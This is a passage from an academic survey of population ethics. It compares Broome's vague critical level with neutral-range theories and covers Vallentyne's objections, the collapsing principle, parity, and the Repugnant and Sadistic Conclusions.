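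Philosophers also define the zero level of wellbeing differently. Thornley lists three standards for a neutral life: non-existence, a life that is neutral at every moment, and a life with nothing good or bad in it. If we are unsure that a life at 0.5 is good for the person as a whole, it is less clear that preferring a few terrible lives to many such lives is sadistic. But we can describe the case without calling any whole life good. If wellbeing is constant throughout each life, then at any moment the people at −10 would be better off dying, and the people at 0.5 would be better off living on. It is still hard to believe that the world with the people at −10 is better.

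### Does a mediocre life wrong anyone?

Vallentyne objects to the claim that adding a person below v is bad. Suppose we can bring about one of two worlds, (∗, 5) and (1, 5), where the asterisk means that the first person doesn't exist. The second person is at 5 either way, and the first person's life could be no better than 1. If v is 2, (∗, 5) has a value of 3 and (1, 5) a value of 2. If we must always do what is best, it is wrong to create the first person. If v is vague and 2 is only one of its admissible values, creating her is wrong on some sharpenings, which Vallentyne calls "vaguely wrong".

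Vallentyne thinks creating the first person isn't even vaguely wrong. He holds that an action is permissible if and only if it wrongs no one, and that an action doesn't wrong a person if no alternative would be better for her. Creating the first person is therefore permissible, since both people are as well off as they could be. This objection doesn't apply to Bykvist's proposal, because if v is zero, adding someone at level 1 is an improvement.

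Two of Vallentyne's other cases, which also involve creating a happy person, count against Bykvist's proposal as well as Broome's:

- In a choice between (∗, 6) and (3, 5), the second world is better if v is below 2, so it would be wrong not to create the first person, even though this would cost the second person one unit. Vallentyne holds that we can't wrong someone by leaving her uncreated.
- In a choice between (5, 5, 5) and (6, ∗, 6), the first world is again better if v is below 2. Vallentyne thinks we should instead make the first and third people better off, since they will exist either way.

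The principle that an action is wrong only if it wrongs someone also has drawbacks. Vallentyne applies it to a choice between one person at 4 and five different people at 1, and concludes that either is permissible, because nobody in either world could have been better off. He acknowledges that many will reject this. His test for when an action wrongs a person is especially controversial when a short delay would lead to a different child. If a couple conceive now, their child will have a severe disability but a life worth living, and if they wait a day, they will have a different, healthy child. By Vallentyne's test, conceiving now doesn't wrong the disabled child, because she could not have had a better life.

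Broome can also resist the objection without rejecting Vallentyne's principle. The step from "worse" to "wrong" assumes that we must always do what is best, and Vallentyne notes that Broome doesn't endorse that assumption in *Weighing Lives*. If v is 2, Broome can say that (1, 5) is worse than (∗, 5) but that we may still bring (1, 5) about. But he must still say that a world can be worse even though nobody in it has a complaint, and Vallentyne rejects this kind of impersonal value.

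## Is neutrality vagueness or incommensurateness?

The theories compared so far all have a single critical level, even if it is vague where that level lies. The same formula also works with a real neutral range. In a theory that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson worked out in 1996, we calculate the value of each world, T − nw, for every wellbeing level w in the range. If two worlds have different numbers of people, one is better when its value is at least as high as the other's at every level. If each world has the higher value at some level, they are incommensurate.

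Suppose the range runs from 1 to 3, and take A = (3, 4) and C = (3, 3, 3) again. C has the higher value at levels below 2 and A at levels above 2, so the two are incommensurate. Broome concludes from the same sums that it is indeterminate which is better.

Rabinowicz calls the theory he defends formally identical to the 1996 one, but Bossert and colleagues showed in 2025 that the two differ slightly. Rabinowicz requires the better world to have a strictly higher value at every level in the range. If we add Cain to A at exactly 3, the worlds with and without him have equal values at level 3, so they are incommensurate on Rabinowicz's rule. The 1996 rule counts adding Cain as an improvement. The rules disagree only when two worlds tie at one end of the range, so the choice between them matters little to the dispute with Broome.

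Bossert and colleagues also prove that a neutral range can't have gaps. Suppose that adding Cain at 1 gives a world incommensurate with A, and so does adding him at 3. If the world with Cain at 2 were at least as good as A, the world with Cain at 3 would be too. If A were at least as good as the world with Cain at 2, it would also be at least as good as the world with Cain at 1. Both contradict the supposition, so the world with Cain at 2 is also incommensurate with A. The proof needs only transitivity and the assumption that raising someone's wellbeing makes a world at least as good as it was.

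### One correct ranking or several permissible ones

Rabinowicz and Qizilbash both interpret this incommensurateness as parity. Rabinowicz analyses value in terms of which attitudes are fitting. One thing is better than another if we must prefer it, and two things are equally good if we must be indifferent between them. They are on a par if we may prefer either. Each level in the neutral range gives a permissible ranking of worlds. Someone who welcomes new people only above level 2.5 prefers A to C, someone who welcomes them above level 1.5 prefers C to A, and neither is making a mistake. More cautious people may base their preferences on an interval of levels within the range and leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

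On Broome's theory, it is determinately true that A is better than C, worse than C or equally as good as C. On Rabinowicz's theory, this is false. In terms of fitting preferences, Broome allows only one permissible ranking, although it is indeterminate which one. Rabinowicz finds this dogmatic, since reasonable people might well set their thresholds at different levels.

Qizilbash (2017) defends both this version of parity and another, on which the two worlds are roughly equal in value. Broome had objected that the neutral range is wide. That poses a difficulty because adding a person hardly seems to leave a world roughly as good both when her life is poor and when it is very satisfying. Qizilbash argues that we can interpret or adjust the idea of rough equality to meet the objection.

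### What explains the incommensurateness?

Broome complains that a neutral range is ad hoc. Sartre's student has to weigh patriotism against love for his mother, which explains why neither option is better. A mere addition involves no such clash, because the larger world has more of whatever value people have.

Rabinowicz replies that incommensurateness doesn't require a clash of values, because the permissibility of different rankings explains it. But Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, objects that this is only a formal point, which doesn't explain why the different rankings are permissible. Usually it is permissible to prefer either of two things because there are reasons on both sides and neither set outweighs the other. If Cain would have a good life and nobody else would be affected, it is unclear what reason there is to prefer the world without him.

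Nebel concludes that two things can be on a par in this way only if each is better than the other in some respect. He rejects the idea that each level in the range is a separate respect in which worlds can be better or worse, comparing it to saying that someone is in one respect a better president because a certain pundit thinks so. Adding a mediocre life to a world of excellent ones raises total wellbeing but creates inequality, so counting equality as a separate value could meet the condition. But that would be a different theory, because the neutral-range formula counts only wellbeing and makes worlds incommensurate even when everyone in both is equally well off.

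Parfit once suggested, in drafts of a manuscript, that a difference in the number of people alone makes worlds only imprecisely comparable, so the value of an extra life may be too small to settle the comparison. Nebel replies that the imprecision should then affect bad lives too. If one person has a wellbeing of −1 and we add another at −1, the result should be no worse on Parfit's suggestion, but it plainly is worse.

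Nebel also argues that Broome's complaint applies to his own view. To show that "better than" is vague, Broome compares a chardonnay with a range of sauvignon blancs, some better than it and some worse, with no sharp border between them. According to Nebel, this comparison is vague because the wines are good in different ways and it is vague how much each way counts. But if a mere addition involves only one value, there is nothing to weigh, and a vague critical level is as unexplained as a neutral range. Broome answers that almost every predicate in ordinary language is vague, so no special explanation is needed. This makes some vagueness in the critical level unsurprising, but it does less to explain a range of vagueness that covers most ordinary lives, which Broome needs if his theory is to keep much of the intuition of neutrality. The predicate "tall", for example, is vague over only a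 small part of the range of human heights.

### The collapsing principle

Broome once had an argument that would have settled the matter. If there is a neutral range, its boundaries are presumably vague. Suppose level 2 is determinately inside the range, but it is indeterminate whether level 3 is inside the range or above it. Adding Cain to A at level 2 determinately does not make the world worse. Adding him at level 3 is determinately better than adding him at level 2, so it doesn't make the world worse either. But it is indeterminate whether adding him at level 3 makes the world better.

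Broome's collapsing principle rules this combination out. In the wording of Broome's later chapter, with "determinately" for his "definitely", it reads:

If X is determinately not Fer than Y, but Y is not determinately not Fer than X, then Y is determinately Fer than X.

Here "Fer than" stands for any comparative, such as "redder than" or "better than". The thought is that if we can deny that X is redder than Y but can't deny that Y is redder than X, this asymmetry should be enough to make Y redder. By this principle, adding Cain at 3 would be determinately better, contrary to what we supposed. So if the upper end of the range is vague, no level can be determinately inside it.

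Erik Carlson published a counterexample in 2004, just as *Weighing Lives* went to press. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that one has rhetorical skills the other lacks. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher. If it does, the skilled one is better, and if it doesn't, they are equally good. So the skilled one is determinately not worse, but it is indeterminate whether she is better. Rabinowicz sees the same structure in a mere addition near the top of the neutral range. The worlds differ only in the extra life, which determinately doesn't make the world worse but may or may not make it better.

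Broome acknowledged the force of this example in a late footnote, but Nebel reports that by 2009 Broome found it unconvincing. Broome changed his mind about the collapsing principle because of a case from Luke Elson. On holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is determinately not a better destination than France, but we can't deny that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is then determinately better than Ireland, which requires France to be determinately large. Comparing France with China likewise shows that France is determinately not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

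Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle is not always true, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases. He points out that Elson's case contains no incommensurateness, because any country that is determinately neither better nor worse than France is equally good. Other philosophers have proposed a weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that Y is either Fer than X or equally F. Elson's example does not refute this principle, and it would still exclude a neutral range, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

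Nebel adds other kinds of counterexample to the principle. Suppose one of two cups of coffee has just enough extra sugar that it is a borderline case of being slightly sweeter than the other. The cup with less sugar is determinately not slightly sweeter, yet the cup with more isn't determinately slightly sweeter either. Constantinescu has suggested that the principle holds only where the vagueness comes from weighing several respects against each other. If so, it doesn't apply to a theory that counts only wellbeing. Either way, Broome can no longer use the principle to rule out a neutral range.

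### Gradation and repeated choices

Broome has since argued, among other things, that incommensurateness seems to come in degrees. As we move from bluish purple towards pure red, the borderline colours get steadily closer to being redder than our reddish orange. Vagueness explains this, because the redder of two borderline colours counts as redder than the orange on more sharpenings. Similarly, adding Cain at 2.8 is an improvement on every sharpening on which adding him at 1.2 is, and on some others. But if both levels are in a neutral range, both additions are simply neither better nor worse than leaving him out.

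Broome doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since gradation may have another source. Rabinowicz's permissible rankings look like one. Adding Cain at 2.8 is better than not adding him on every ranking where adding him at 1.2 is better, and on some others too.

Broome puts more weight on an argument about choice. Suppose Sartre's student can leave France by a fairly safe route, but decides to stay with his mother. The next day only a dangerous route is open, and he takes it. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If staying is incommensurate with both journeys, each choice seems permissible. But if it is only vague which option is better, he must have gone wrong somewhere, because on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous journey. It may still be indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

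Rabinowicz would say that the student's choices reveal cyclic preferences. The student prefers staying to the safe route, the dangerous route to staying, and the safe route to the dangerous one. No permissible ranking has this form. Broome replies that we need to know why such cycles are impermissible. If the reason is that they lead to bad outcomes like the student's, that explains nothing. If preferences can't be cyclic at all, the student must have changed his preferences overnight, which can be reasonable.

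The same pattern can arise with populations. Suppose we first decline to add Cain at 2.5 and then choose to add him at 1.5. If v is below 2.5, the first choice rejected an improvement, and if v is above 1.5, the second made the world worse. Whatever the value of v, at least one of these is true. But Broome's argument assumes that goodness determines what we ought to do. He leaves open the possibility that a couple may disregard the value of a new life when deciding whether to have a child. If they may, neither choice is necessarily wrong. The argument therefore favours vagueness only where we are obliged to do what is best.

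Broome grants that it makes little practical difference in a single choice which account is right. If two options are incommensurate, it is not true that we ought to choose either of them. If it is vague which is better, we can neither assert nor deny that we ought to choose a particular one.

### Two meanings of neutrality

Rabinowicz answers the greediness objection by separating two meanings of "neutral". A change is weakly neutral if, on its own, it makes the world neither better nor worse. It is strongly neutral if it also never cancels a gain or a loss, so that a world that is better than another is still better after the change. Only strong neutrality excludes greediness. Broome first describes the neutrality intuition as saying that adding a person has no positive or negative value in itself, which Rabinowicz reads in the weak sense. Later, Broome says the intuition was attractive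 because adding a person seemed not to have a value that counts against other values.

Cullity's three worlds show that strong neutrality is impossible over a range of levels, so we can keep only the weak kind. Whether that is enough depends on why we wanted neutrality. Weak neutrality is enough for someone who merely thinks that an extra happy child makes the world neither better nor worse, but it does not allow an economist to leave population out of a cost-benefit analysis. It also brings back Broome's first complaint. Nebel asks what value counts against other values if adding a person can do so.

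### The Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions with a range

A neutral range that starts at zero has a clear advantage over a vague critical level, because it makes both the Sadistic Conclusion and the Repugnant Conclusion false. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4. Lives above zero have positive value when measured against the bottom of the range, so adding terrible lives is never better than adding any number of them, which rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. Lives barely above zero have negative value when measured against the top, so no number of them is better than excellent lives, which rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level v is instead vague between 0 and 4, as on Broome's theory, each conclusion is indeterminate, and at least one of them is true on every sharpening.

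Nebel points out that a neutral range still implies weaker versions of the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. For any population of excellent lives, there is some larger population of mediocre lives that it is not better than, and adding terrible lives is not always worse than adding mediocre ones. For instance, ten lives at −10 and a hundred at 2 are incommensurate. On Broome's theory it is indeterminate whether the ten terrible lives are worse, but with a neutral range it is false that they are. Someone who is sure that they are worse may find the neutral range harder to accept, even though it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

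*Getting Personal* (Rabinowicz 2022) explores a different interpretation of the range, in which the lives inside it are neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who live them. This removes the awkward gap between what is good for a person and what is good for the world, because every life that is better for a person than non-existence lies above the range, and adding it is an improvement. Adding bad lives is then always worse than adding good ones. Rabinowicz had argued in 2009 that this interpretation also deals with the Repugnant Conclusion. The range separates lives worth living from lives worse than non-existence, so on his argument a life worth living can't be only marginally better than a bad one.

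Nebel objects that a life just above the range is still barely better than non-existence, and that enough such lives outweigh any population of excellent ones. Nebel also imagines a lizard whose whole life is two minutes of mild pleasure. Rabinowicz has to place such lizard lives inside the range to avoid saying that enough of them are better than a population of excellent lives. But it is hard to see why we might prefer non-existence for the lizard's sake when its life contains nothing bad.

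### Incommensurateness within a life

Thornley raises a similar difficulty for every theory with a range of critical levels, including Broome's. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4. Take ten wonderful lives at 100 and add 667 lives at 1, each with a little happiness and no suffering. At level 4, this population has a value of 960 − 2,001 = −1,041. Ten awful lives at −100 have a value of −1,040. So the wonderful and mildly happy lives together are not better than the awful lives or, on Broome's theory, not determinately better. Thornley calls this Maximal Greediness. Moving the range doesn't help, because some lives with only a little happiness, or only a little suffering, will still fall inside it.

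Thornley's remedy is to stop measuring wellbeing with a single number. In the simplest version, a life contains happiness h and suffering s, and there is no precise rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. The value of a life is rh − (1 − r)s, where r is the weight of happiness. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, one population is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every weight in that range.

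| Life | Happiness | Suffering | Value if r = 0.4 | Value if r = 0.6 | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | equally good |
| Mildly happy | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | better |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | −0.4 | 1.4 | incommensurate |

This gives Broome the explanation he asked for, since there are now two things to weigh against each other, as in the case of Sartre's student. If we call a life good for a person when it is better than a blank one, a life is good to add exactly when it is good for the person, and the Sadistic Conclusion is false. Mildly happy lives can no longer cancel any good, but mixed lives still can. If we add more than 1,000 mixed lives to ten lives with 100 units of happiness and no suffering, the result is not better than an empty world. The Repugnant Conclusion also remains for mildly happy lives, since for any population of wonderful lives, a large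 enough population of mildly happy ones is better.

Nebel also places the incommensurability within wellbeing, but to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On Nebel's theory, lives barely worth living never contain a greater sum of wellbeing than a population of excellent lives, however many there are. Such a theory faces a problem with a series of lives that runs from excellent to barely worth living, each slightly worse than the one before. If enough lives of each kind were always better than any population of the kind before, enough lives at the end would be better than any population of excellent ones. So at some point in the series, no increase in numbers can outweigh a slight loss in quality. Nebel argues that the theory should use parity, which would at least allow the two populations at that point to be on a par.

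Thornley gives a further reason to look within lives by comparing a turbulent life of great joys and terrible lows with a drab one of Muzak and potatoes. If neither is better, adding ketchup to the drab life improves it without making it better than the turbulent one, so the two lives were not equally good to begin with. Neither a vague critical level nor a neutral range can account for this, because the number of people is the same. In *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives*, a reply to Rabinowicz, Broome (2022) accepts that some pairs of lives are indeterminately related, though Thornley notes that Broome doesn't explain why.

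Broome could explain it by treating the weights of happiness and suffering as vague. Vagueness would then come from competing considerations, as Nebel thinks it should. But on every sharpening, adding a blank life would be exactly neutral. The result would be close to Bykvist's proposal, and Broome would have to give up his judgement that a life spent entirely in a coma is better not started.
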